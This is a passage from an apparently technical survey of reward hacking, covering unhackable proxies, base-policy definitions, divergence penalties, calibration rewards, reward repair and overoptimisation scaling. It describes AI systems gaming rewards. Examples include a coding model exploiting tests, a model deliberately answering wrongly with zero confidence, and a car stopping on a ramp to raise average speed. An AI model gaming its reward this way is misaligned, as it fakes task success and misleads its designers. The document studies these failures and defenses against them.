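This happens because the three occupancy measures lie on a single line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that the theorem fails for every such set and gives a corrected version that excludes them. If the occupancy measures don't all lie on one line, the differences between them point in at least two independent directions, and a trivial reward has to give zero in each. The trivial rewards then have at least two dimensions fewer than the space of all rewards, so a path from $R_1$ to $-R_1$ can go around them. When the occupancy measures do lie on one line, the trivial rewards have only one dimension fewer, and they separate $R_1$ from $-R_1$. The original proof mistakenly counted independent occupancy measures instead of independent differences.

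The correction is minor for larger sets, because their policies rarely happen to lie on one line. But two points always lie on a line, so the theorem fails for every set of two policies.

### Simplifications

An unhackable proxy may split ties in the true reward as well as create new ones. A designer who wants a simpler reward only wants to create them. Skalse and colleagues therefore define a narrower relation. On a given policy set, $R_2$ is a *simplification* of $R_1$ if it meets three conditions:

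- It reverses no ranking: wherever $J_1(\pi')>J_1(\pi)$, also $J_2(\pi')\ge J_2(\pi)$.
- It keeps every tie: policies with equal returns under $R_1$ have equal returns under $R_2$.
- It adds a tie: $R_2$ gives the same return to at least one pair that $R_1$ ranks strictly.

In the cleaning example with fixed choices, counting rooms is a simplification of the true reward [1, 1.5, 2]. The proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification of [1, 1, 1], although the two are unhackable, because it assigns different rewards to the attic and the kitchen.

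Any two simplifications of the same reward are unhackable with respect to each other, but two rewards that share a simplification can still be hackable with respect to each other. For example, if two people's values both simplify to the same coarse reward, they may still disagree about the details.

A simplification doesn't always exist, because the rotation now has to preserve every tie in the true reward. Theorem 3 gives the condition. Divide the policies into groups $E_1,\dots,E_m$ with equal true returns. In each group, pick one policy and subtract its occupancy measure from those of all the members, which gives a set of differences $Z_i$. A non-trivial simplification exists if and only if

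$$\dim(Z_1\cup\dots\cup Z_m)\le\dim(\mathcal F(\Pi))-2$$

The left side is the number of independent directions in which policies differ without changing the true return. The right side is the number of independent directions in which the policies differ at all, minus two. The condition therefore requires at least two independent directions beyond those that leave the true return unchanged. With just one, the true reward can only be rescaled, set to zero or reversed in sign.

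This reading of $\dim(\mathcal F(\Pi))$ makes the same correction as before. Skalse and colleagues count linearly independent occupancy measures, which gives one more than the number of independent differences between them. Their count for the three boats is 2. Since the true reward has no ties, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0 and wrongly implies that a simplification exists. Counting differences gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false, so the condition correctly rules out a simplification.

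Corollary 3 covers true rewards that give every policy a different return. The left side is then zero, so a non-trivial simplification exists as long as the occupancy measures don't lie on one line. The original corollary also includes sets of just two policies, but giving both policies the same return makes the proxy trivial.

### Two states and two actions

Skalse and colleagues work through an environment small enough to list every case. It has two states, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1, and each action takes the agent to the state of the same number. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.5. Write $r_{sa}$ for the reward for action $a$ in state $s$. The four deterministic policies have these returns:

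| Policy | Action in state 0 | Action in state 1 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to 0 | 0 | 0 | $1.5r_{00}+0.5r_{10}$ |
| Stay | 0 | 1 | $r_{00}+r_{11}$ |
| Switch | 1 | 0 | $r_{01}+r_{10}$ |
| Go to 1 | 1 | 1 | $0.5r_{01}+1.5r_{11}$ |

Four policies have 24 strict orderings, but only 12 of them come from a reward function. The reason is that the four returns always satisfy one equation:

$$2J(\text{Go to 0})+2J(\text{Go to 1})=3J(\text{Stay})+J(\text{Switch})$$

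Eight orderings put both "go" policies above the other two or both below them, so the two sides of the equation can't be equal. Another four put Stay at one end and Switch between the "go" policies. These fail because Stay has three times the weight of Switch, so Switch would have to be at the opposite end from Stay, beyond both "go" policies.

Here are the six possible orderings in which Go to 0 is worse than Go to 1, with the pairs that a non-trivial simplification can merge. The other six are these orderings reversed, and they allow the same mergers.

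| Ordering, worst to best | Pairs that can merge |
|---|---|
| Stay, Go to 0, Go to 1, Switch | Stay and Go to 0; Go to 0 and Go to 1 |
| Go to 0, Stay, Go to 1, Switch | Go to 0 and Stay; Go to 1 and Switch |
| Go to 0, Stay, Switch, Go to 1 | Stay and Switch; Switch and Go to 1 |
| Go to 0, Switch, Stay, Go to 1 | Go to 0 and Switch; Switch and Stay |
| Switch, Go to 0, Stay, Go to 1 | Switch and Go to 0; Stay and Go to 1 |
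| Switch, Go to 0, Go to 1, Stay | Go to 0 and Go to 1; Go to 1 and Stay |

Each ordering has three neighbouring pairs, and two of them can merge. (The paper's main text mentions only one mergeable pair per ordering, but the list in its appendix includes both.) In the second row, the pair that can't merge is Stay and Go to 1. If those two tied, the equation would put Go to 0 halfway between them and Switch, but Go to 0 is the worst policy in this ordering. The equation also shows that if any three policies tie, so does the fourth.

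A reward that already has a tie can't be simplified further here. For example, setting $r_{00}=0$, $r_{01}=3$, $r_{10}=2$ and $r_{11}=1$ gives returns of 1 for both Go to 0 and Stay, 3 for Go to 1 and 5 for Switch. The four policies differ in two independent directions. The tie uses one of them, which leaves only one free, but Theorem 3 requires two.

### How useful such proxies are

The proof of Theorem 2 is not much help to a designer. It starts from the true reward, which the designer doesn't have, and stops at the first tie between policies, so the resulting proxy is usually almost a copy of the true reward and no easier to write down. For example, an environment with ten states and four actions has 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, deterministic policies. Their returns are likely to be so close together that a tiny rotation of the reward ties two of them.

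This objection applies only to the construction, not to every unhackable proxy on a finite set of policies. Counting rooms, for example, gives all three single-room policies the same value and is easier to specify than a value for each room. But the designer still has to know enough about the true values to be sure that counting is safe, and the guarantee no longer holds once the robot can act at random.

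Some infinite sets of policies also allow simplifications. Suppose policies A, B and C have true returns of 2, 1 and 0, and proxy returns of 1, 0 and 0. Skalse and colleagues point out that the proxy remains a simplification if the agent can also choose any random mixture of B and C. It stops being one if the agent can mix A with B and C. Playing A 40 percent of the time and C otherwise has a true return of 0.8 and a proxy return of 0.4, while playing A 10 percent of the time and B otherwise has a true return of 1.1 and a proxy return of 0.1, so the two returns rank these mixtures in opposite orders.

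A more practical restriction is to consider only the policies that a training run actually passes through. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, do this for language models that train on an automatic check of their answers. They assume that the check stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, though it may also accept wrong ones, and that training follows the exact gradient without noise. Let $p$ be the proportion of answers that the check accepts and $q$ the proportion of those that are wrong. The proportion of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. Writing a dot for the rate of change during training, the run contains a hackable pair if and only if at some moment

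$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the rate at which accepted errors replace correct answers, and the right side is the gain in correct answers from rising acceptance. Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 60 percent while the wrong share of accepted answers rises from 20 to 30 percent. Correct answers rise from 40 to 42 percent of the total, so the model improves even though accepted errors rise from 10 to 18 percent. If the wrong share rises to 40 percent instead, correct answers fall to 36 percent.

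A proxy can therefore be unhackable along one training run but hackable in general. Developers can't confirm from the training data that a proxy is unhackable along a given run. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, answers and verdicts has the same distribution whether or not some accepted answers are wrong. To find out, developers need separate information about correctness, such as an audit of some of the answers.

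The smallest useful set has two policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable on the set containing the proxy's own optimal policy and a reference policy. This means only that the proxy's optimal policy can't beat the reference policy on the proxy while doing worse on the true reward. The guarantee is much weaker than agreement on all policies, but it covers the policy that training is meant to find.

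### Rewards for honest confidence

In the narrow domain of confidence calibration, we can say exactly which rewards are safe in a weaker sense. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, consider a language model that answers a question and states its confidence $c$, a number between 0 and 1. The model receives $f(c)$ if the answer is right and $g(c)$ if it is wrong. They call such a scheme "non-hackable" if the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true probability of being right, and if an honest model's expected reward increases with that probability.

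Let $p$ be the true probability. The expected reward for stating $c$ is

$$E(c,p)=p\,f(c)+(1-p)\,g(c)$$

If honesty is optimal, the slope of $E$ in $c$ is zero at $c=p$, so $p\,f'(p)+(1-p)\,g'(p)=0$. This must hold for every $p$, and rearranging it gives

$$\frac{f'(c)}{c-1}=\frac{g'(c)}{c}=h(c)$$

where $h$ is simply a name for the common value. Substituting back, the slope of $E$ at any $c$ is $(c-p)\,h(c)$. If $h$ is negative everywhere, the expected reward rises until $c$ reaches $p$ and falls afterwards, so honesty is the unique optimum.

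An honest model's expected reward is $c\,f(c)+(1-c)\,g(c)$. Its slope is $f(c)-g(c)$, because the remaining terms cancel. The expected reward therefore increases with the model's chance of being right as long as a right answer earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Since $f$ rises with confidence and $g$ falls, it is enough to check that $f\ge g$ as confidence approaches 0.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Using its negative as the reward gives $f(c)=-(1-c)^2$ for a right answer and $g(c)=-c^2$ for a wrong one. Then $h(c)=-2$, so reporting confidence honestly is optimal. But at zero confidence $f$ is −1 and $g$ is 0, so the second condition fails. A model that honestly reports a 50 percent chance of being right earns −0.25 on average, while one that writes gibberish and reports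 zero confidence earns 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) adds 1 to the Brier reward for a correct answer. At zero confidence, the rewards for a correct answer, $f(0)$, and a wrong one, $g(0)$, are then both 0. An honest model with probability $c$ of being correct earns $c^2$ on average, which rises with $c$. If the Brier term has weight $k$, then $f(0)=1-k$ and $g(0)=0$, so the scheme is non-hackable only for $k\le1$. At $k=2$, an honest model earns $c(2c-1)$ on average, which is negative when $c$ is below 50 percent. On such questions, the model does better by deliberately answering wrongly with zero confidence, which earns 0.

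Tan and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 (3B), with these rewards. With the Brier score alone, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. The other schemes are easiest to compare on a set of reading questions from which the researchers had removed some of the source texts:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
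| Correctness plus Brier, $k=1$ | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness plus Brier, $k=2$ | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |

With $k=2$, the model lost about a sixth of its accuracy on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that it gives up on questions it is unsure about. The same reward left accuracy almost unchanged on one set of mathematics problems and reduced it to nearly zero on another, so the theory identifies the incentive but does not predict when a model will act on it.

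"Non-hackable" here describes only the optimum, and the reward and accuracy can still disagree on other policies. With $k=1$ the expected reward is $p^2-(c-p)^2$. A model that is right 60 percent of the time but always claims 95 percent confidence earns 0.2375, while a model that is right half the time and claims 50 percent confidence earns 0.25. Switching from the first to the second raises the reward and lowers accuracy, so if accuracy is the true reward, the pair is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. The best policy is still to answer as well as possible and report confidence honestly, but training may pass through worse policies or stop before reaching the best one. One scheme that satisfies all the conditions, a hybrid of the Brier score and a logarithmic score, reached only 33.1 percent on the easy questions of a mathematics dataset, compared with 53.1 percent for training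 on correctness alone.

The result also assumes that the checker marks answers correctly. If it accepts some wrong answers, the optimal confidence is the probability that the answer passes the check, and a model can get more reward by getting better at producing wrong answers that the checker accepts.

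## Defining hacking relative to a base policy

A proxy that never misranks two policies exists only for restricted sets of policies. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore accept that a useful proxy will misrank some policies, and ask which of these failures should count as reward hacking. They set two requirements for a definition.

A definition of reward hacking must separate reasonable proxies from rewards that have nothing to do with the goal, such as one that an engineer loaded from the wrong file. It must also specify how bad the result has to be to count as hacking. Optimising a learned reward for too long eventually makes a language model write nonsense, which everyone counts as hacking, but most people wouldn't if the answers were only mediocre.

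Laidlaw and colleagues meet both requirements by using a base policy, the policy from which optimisation starts. For a self-driving car, this might be a policy that imitates human driving. For a chatbot, it is the model before reinforcement learning.

### Correlation under ordinary behaviour

Designers who write a reward by hand, they argue, picture a range of behaviour and choose something that tracks their goal within that range. Their Definition 4.1 turns this into a condition on the proxy $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$. Draw states and actions from the base policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to 1. Then $\tilde R$ is an *r-correlated proxy* if

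$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\left[\frac{\tilde R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R-J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right]=r>0$$

Here $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. With this scaling, a return $J$ is an average reward per step. The expression is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

In a slightly larger version of the toy boat race, a boat can race, drift or circle in the lagoon. The score gives 2 for a step of racing, 0 for drifting and 3 for circling, while the true reward gives 1 for racing and 0 for the rest. Human players, who serve as the base policy, race half the time, drift 40 percent of the time and circle 10 percent of the time. Their average score is 1.3 and their average true reward is 0.5. The covariance of the two rewards is 0.35 and their standard deviations are 1.1 and 0.5.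 The score is therefore a proxy, since its correlation with the true reward is 0.35/0.55, or about 0.64.

The reward from the wrong file, which gives 1 for circling and 0 for everything else, has a correlation of −1/3 with the true reward under the same players, so it isn't a proxy. A constant reward isn't a proxy either, because it has no variance and therefore no correlation with the true reward. The strict definition of Skalse and colleagues couldn't exclude either of these rewards.

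Learned rewards usually meet the correlation condition too. If a reward model's mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least $1-\varepsilon$. For example, an error of 20 percent of the variance guarantees a correlation of at least 0.8. The condition does not limit how far the proxy and the true reward diverge in situations the base policy never reaches.

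### Falling below the base policy

The base policy also supplies the threshold. Under Definition 4.2, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for an r-correlated proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. The proxy is *hackable* if this happens for some policy that is optimal under it:

$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{base}},R)\quad\text{for some}\quad \pi\in\arg\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\tilde R)$$

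Comparing against the base policy is a practical choice, because a designer whose optimised policy does worse than the base policy would have been better off keeping the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues' main example is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers where an on-ramp joins a highway. The true reward is the negative of the average commute time, and the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving. When cars drive this way, commutes tend to be shorter when average speed is higher, so speed is a correlated proxy.

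A self-driving car optimised for average speed stopped indefinitely on the on-ramp. The cars behind it couldn't merge, so highway traffic never had to slow down for them and the average speed rose, but the blocked drivers' commutes grew without limit. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation between average speed and commute time under human driving gave no information about what would happen if a car did.

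### A lower bound on the true return

If hacking comes from visiting situations that are rare under the base policy, staying close to the base policy should prevent it. Theorem 5.1 makes this quantitative. It measures closeness by the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures $\mu_\pi$ and $\mu_{\text{base}}$:

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{(\mu_\pi(s,a)-\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a))^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

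A policy that confines itself to half of what the base policy does, and does it twice as often, has a divergence of 1. One that confines itself to a fifth has a divergence of 4. Let $G$ be a policy's gain in true return over the base policy, divided by $\sigma_R$, and let $g$ be its gain in proxy return, divided by $\sigma_{\tilde R}$. Both gains are then in standard deviations. For any policy that never goes where the base policy never goes,

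$$G\ \ge\ \frac1r\Bigl(g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Bigr)$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then subtracts $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy uncorrelated with the true reward under the base policy, and its variance there is $1-r^2$. Moving from the base policy to $\pi$ changes the remainder's average by the proxy gain minus $r$ times the true gain. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this change can't exceed the square root of the product of the variance and the divergence. Rearranging gives the theorem.

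Suppose the correlation is 0.8, so that $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is 0.6, and the proxy gain is 1 standard deviation. If the divergence is 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5 standard deviations. If the divergence is 4, the lower bound is (1 − 1.2)/0.8 = −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the base policy.

A weaker correlation does not give a better guarantee, despite the factor $1/r$, because the proxy gain can never exceed the square root of the divergence. The gain of 1 at a divergence of 1 was therefore the best possible case. With a correlation of 0.1, the best guarantee at the same divergence is only about 0.05.

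Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a sharper bound by finding the worst true reward that has the given correlation with the proxy. They show that the true gain $G$ is at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

For a correlation of 0.8, a gain of 1 and a divergence of 1, this bound guarantees 0.8 instead of 0.5. At a divergence of 4, it is about −0.24. Both bounds turn positive at the same point, when $g^2$ exceeds $(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the sharper one raises the guarantee for policies that already had one but doesn't cover any others.

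We can check both bounds on the boat. A boat that always circles does so ten times as often as the human players, which gives a divergence of 9. Its score rises by 1.55 standard deviations. Theorem 5.1 allows the true return to fall by up to 1.21 standard deviations, and the bound of Liu and colleagues allows a fall of up to 1. The true return drops from 0.5 to 0, which is exactly 1 standard deviation.

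A designer can't compute the true gain but can maximise the lower bound. Dropping the constants leaves the objective

$$J(\pi,\tilde R)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2},\qquad \lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

The base policy has a divergence of 0 and a bound of 0, so a policy that maximises this objective never does worse than the base policy. Whether it does better depends on the environment. For every correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but no policy has a positive bound, and other cases in which maximising the bound gives the best policy under the true reward.

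### Which divergence to penalise

Chatbot developers already penalise a model for departing from a base model. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to compare the two models' *action distributions*, the probabilities each assigns to its next output in a given situation. The theorem supports changing both the divergence and the distributions it compares.

Small changes in action can add up. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step has a similar action distribution, but the patient's blood glucose eventually drifts far outside the healthy range. The occupancy measure reflects this drift because it depends on which states the policy reaches.

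Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this weakness affects every penalty built from a standard family of divergences between action distributions, at any scale. Their construction centers on an agent that usually starts in a good state and at each step has a small chance of slipping permanently into a bad one. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that slips with probability 1 percent spends about half its discounted time in the good state. Raising that probability to 2 percent reduces the share to about a third. With a discount factor of 0.999 and probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 percent, the shift in occupancy is almost the same, but the change in action probabilities is ten times smaller. The penalty can therefore be made arbitrarily small while the true return still falls and the proxy return rises.

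The distinction disappears for an ordinary chatbot that receives a prompt and gives one response, because the occupancy measure is just the distribution of prompts combined with the distribution of responses. The two measures also agree for KL divergence if each token counts as a separate action, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. Agents that use tools or hold long conversations don't meet these conditions, because their environment can respond unpredictably.

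The choice between KL and chi-squared divergence matters even for chatbots. Suppose 1 percent of a trained model's output is text that is a thousand times more likely under that model than under the base model. KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so this text adds about 0.07 to it. Chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, less 1, so the same text adds about 10. A KL penalty can therefore be too small to deter some high-scoring nonsense that a chi-squared penalty would deter.

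### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition and the penalties together in the traffic environment and four others. In a simulated pandemic, the agent sets the level of lockdown and the proxy leaves out the political cost. The base policy there imitated a mixture of real and hand-designed government strategies. In the diabetes simulator, the true reward measures the patient's health risk and the proxy emphasises the cost of insulin. Its base policy imitated a standard insulin controller. For the chatbot, a reward model with 70 million parameters was the proxy and one with 8 billion stood in for the true reward. The fifth environment was a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes.

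In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising the proxy without a penalty pushed the true return below the base policy's. This suggests that the definition covers familiar cases. It is weaker evidence that the definition correctly separates hacking from other behaviour, because the environments were already known as examples of reward hacking.

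The table gives the median true return over five training runs with different random seeds. Higher is better. Each penalty is shown at the strength that worked best for it.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Grid world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
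| Action distribution, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action distribution, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State occupancy, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| State occupancy, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| State-action occupancy, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
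| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The best occupancy penalty closed about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose environments, but only 21 percent in the pandemic environment. Action penalties gave no useful improvement in the glucose or pandemic environments. One of them beat the base policy by 0.06 in the pandemic environment, but this was no larger than the spread between seeds. In traffic, the advantage of occupancy penalties depends on the version. Penalising state occupancy alone with chi-squared did worse than either action penalty, and penalising it with KL gave results that varied widely between seeds.

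For the chatbot, chi-squared did slightly better than KL, and its results varied less. A language model acting as judge preferred the chi-squared models to the base model in 52 to 54 percent of comparisons on every seed. With KL the range was 12 to 54 percent, because one of the five runs ended in reward hacking. The larger reward model was also a proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train a policy on it because they had found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

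The main weakness of these comparisons is how the researchers set the strength of each penalty. They tried a range of values and reported the one with the highest true return, which a designer cannot measure. The choice matters a great deal. In the traffic environment, cutting the best chi-squared coefficient for state-action occupancy to a quarter changed the median from −1.15 to −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. In principle the theorem gives the right value, but it requires the correlation $r$, which cannot be calculated without the true reward.

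Liu and colleagues raise this objection and instead choose $r$ by the resulting policy's worst-case return. They also found that the algorithm departs from the theorem in practice. Occupancy measures are too complicated to compute exactly, so the algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour and uses its output to estimate the ratio between their occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues' implementation updated this network too little, and some of the resulting policies still visited situations that the base policy never reached. No correlation constrains the true reward in those situations, so nothing limits the loss. Training the second network for longer substantially reduced these visits.

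### Verdicts that depend on the base policy

Definition 4.2 can miss obvious gaming when the base policy is weak. Suppose the base policy is a coding model that solves 30 of 100 tasks honestly. After reinforcement learning, the model solves 40 honestly and cheats on another 50 by exploiting the tests. If the true reward is 1 for an honest solution and 0 otherwise, the true return has risen from 30 to 40. No reward hacking has occurred under the definition, although a study of cheating rates would count 50 cheats.

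A defender of the definition can reasonably reply that the true reward scores behaviour exactly as the designer intends, so a designer who prefers an honest failure to a disguised one should give cheating a negative value. At −1 per cheat, the true return falls to −10 and the training counts as hacking. But if the designer is indifferent between a cheat and a failure, the trained model is an improvement, and optimising was the right choice. The definition therefore classifies the outcome of training as a whole without identifying which of the model's actions were hacks, so counting hacks requires a different definition.

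The choice of base policy can also determine whether a reward is a proxy. Suppose the boat's human players had discovered the lagoon, so that they still race half the time but circle 40 percent of the time and drift for the remaining 10 percent. Their true return is still 0.5, but the covariance between score and true reward is now −0.1. The score is therefore no longer a proxy, and a boat that only circles is no longer hacking. The more a base policy already exploits a fault in the reward, the less likely further exploitation is to count as hacking. This could affect language models whose base policy learned from the outputs of earlier models that cheated.

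The natural reply is to use the behaviour the designer had in mind when choosing the reward as the base policy. This fits Laidlaw and colleagues' account of how proxies arise, but calculating the penalty requires samples from an actual policy, which can't be drawn from behaviour the designer only imagined.

By stipulation, a reward with zero or negative correlation can't be hacked. This is the intended result for the wrong file, but it is less satisfying near the cutoff. A designer would hardly notice the difference between a correlation of 0.01 and a correlation of 0, yet only the first makes a reward hackable in principle. The theorem makes the cutoff matter less, because it guarantees almost nothing at a correlation of 0.01.

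A safe reward can fail the correlation test. In the original toy race with two states, suppose the base policy leaves the track with probability 1/9, and the true reward is shaped with a potential of −20 in the lagoon and 0 on the track. The shaped reward is 1 for staying on the track, −17 for moving to the lagoon and 2 for each step there. A boat that always stays on the track gets 10 and a boat that leaves at once gets 1, as under the true reward, and the two rewards rank every policy alike. Yet their correlation under the base policy is about −0.35, because Definition 4.1 compares rewards step by step and shaping moves reward from one step to another. Comparing the returns of whole runs would fix this example, since shaping shifts them all by the same amount. But the bound would then depend on the divergence between distributions of whole runs, which is never smaller than the divergence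 between occupancy measures and is often far larger.

The threshold has a problem of its own, which is that it measures whether a policy is worse than the base policy but not how much worse. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, use the example of a robot that knocks over a vase. The outcome is worse than having no robot, but it isn't a catastrophe. They therefore use two reference points. The *baseline value* $V^{\varnothing}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys an agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return if the world follows a very simple course that has nothing to do with what the designer wants, such as a random arrangement of blocks where a city stood in the game Minecraft. A return $V$ is *η-catastrophic*, for $\eta$ between 0 and 1, if

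$$V\le \eta V^{\perp}+(1-\eta)V^{\varnothing}$$

In the worked example, the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent with a return of 3.9 or less has destroyed at least half of the value available without it.

Using no agent as the baseline also partly addresses the concern about weak base policies. If the base policy does more harm than having no agent, a trained policy can beat it and still do harm. Marklund and colleagues would call that result detrimental, but it would not count as hacking under Definition 4.2. Conversely, a trained assistant can be useful but less so than the model it replaced. Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold is the relevant one for a developer deciding whether to release the new model.

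### Repairing the proxy instead of penalising the policy

A weak base policy also limits what a penalty can achieve, because a penalty strong enough to stop the trained policy from exploiting the proxy also keeps it close to the base policy's poor behaviour. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* therefore changes the reward itself, adding a learned correction to the designer's proxy. Each round of the method trains a policy on the current reward, then collects preferences between that policy's runs and those of a reference policy, which serves as the base policy. It then fits the correction to these preferences, mainly by lowering the reward for runs that the proxy had overrated.

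The paper proves that if a round leaves the trained policy unchanged, its true return is at least as high as the reference policy's. The proof uses *regret*, the amount a run loses compared with acting optimally. The trained policy is optimal under the repaired reward, so its runs have zero regret under that reward, and no run of the reference policy can have less. The repaired reward agrees with the recorded preferences, which are based on regret under the true reward, so no run of the trained policy has more true regret than any run of the reference policy.

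This inequality gives the strict guarantee already described, which covers only the trained policy and the reference policy. It also makes the repaired reward unhackable under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, with the reference policy as the base. For these two policies, the two definitions differ only if the policies tie on the repaired reward. If the trained policy then has a lower true return, Laidlaw and colleagues' definition counts this as hacking, but it is not a strict reversal.

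Neither guarantee covers a third policy. This matters even for Definition 4.2, which calls a proxy hackable if *some* optimal policy does worse than the base policy. A repaired reward may have several optimal policies, and the proof covers only the one whose runs were used in the comparisons.

The theorem's assumptions are also demanding. People must compare every pair of runs without error and judge them by regret, the repaired reward must fit all their answers, and training must find an optimal policy. The experiments relaxed several of these assumptions. They used simulated preferences with some noise, based on total true reward instead of regret, and needed 361 comparisons per round in the traffic environment and 6,241 in the pandemic environment. The repaired rewards still produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments tested. These were the environments of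 Laidlaw and colleagues, without the chatbot and with a harder grid world. The method also matched or beat every alternative when the reference policy was random, though the theorem then guarantees only a result no worse than acting at random.

The assumption about optimal policies mattered. When the researchers trained new policies on the repaired rewards for longer than they had during the repair, performance held steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic environments. In the glucose environment it eventually deteriorated, because the longer training exposed faults that had not appeared during the repair.

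## How much optimisation a proxy can bear

Comparing a trained policy with the base policy shows whether optimisation did harm overall, but not whether stopping earlier would have been better. Other definitions therefore look at the whole course of optimisation and say that hacking begins when the true reward starts to fall after rising along with the proxy. Researchers often describe this as Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

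*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example small enough that the whole curve can be computed. A model's base policy chooses among three answers to a prompt, with probabilities of 49, 49 and 2 percent. Their true rewards are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and their proxy rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The two rewards have a correlation of 0.88 under the base policy, but the rare third answer has the highest proxy reward and the lowest true reward.

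*Exponential tilting* optimises the proxy by multiplying each answer's probability under the base policy by $e^{\lambda\times\text{proxy}}$ and rescaling the results to sum to 1. It gives the highest average proxy reward possible for a given KL divergence from the base policy, measured here in nats (units based on natural logarithms). A larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimisation.

| $\lambda$ | KL divergence | Share of third answer | Proxy reward | True reward |
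|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 30 | 0.61 | 7% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 200 | 2.30 | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| No limit | 3.91 | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

At first, optimisation mostly replaces the second answer with the first, which improves both rewards. Once the second answer has almost gone, optimisation can raise the proxy only by replacing the first answer with the third. The true reward peaks near $\lambda=30$. At $\lambda=100$ the model is past the peak but still better than the base policy, so it has hacked the proxy by the turning-point standard but not by Laidlaw and colleagues' threshold.

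Karwowski and colleagues rescale the true return so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1, then measure the fall from the peak to the end of the curve. Here the fall is 0.92. The peak depends on the method of optimisation as well as the pair of rewards, because another method could pass through different policies.

### Curves for language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves for models of the GPT-3 series in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings was too expensive, so they replaced human judgement with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

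They used two methods of optimisation. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers from an unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its KL divergence from the base model is $\log n-(n-1)/n$ under the standard formula. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

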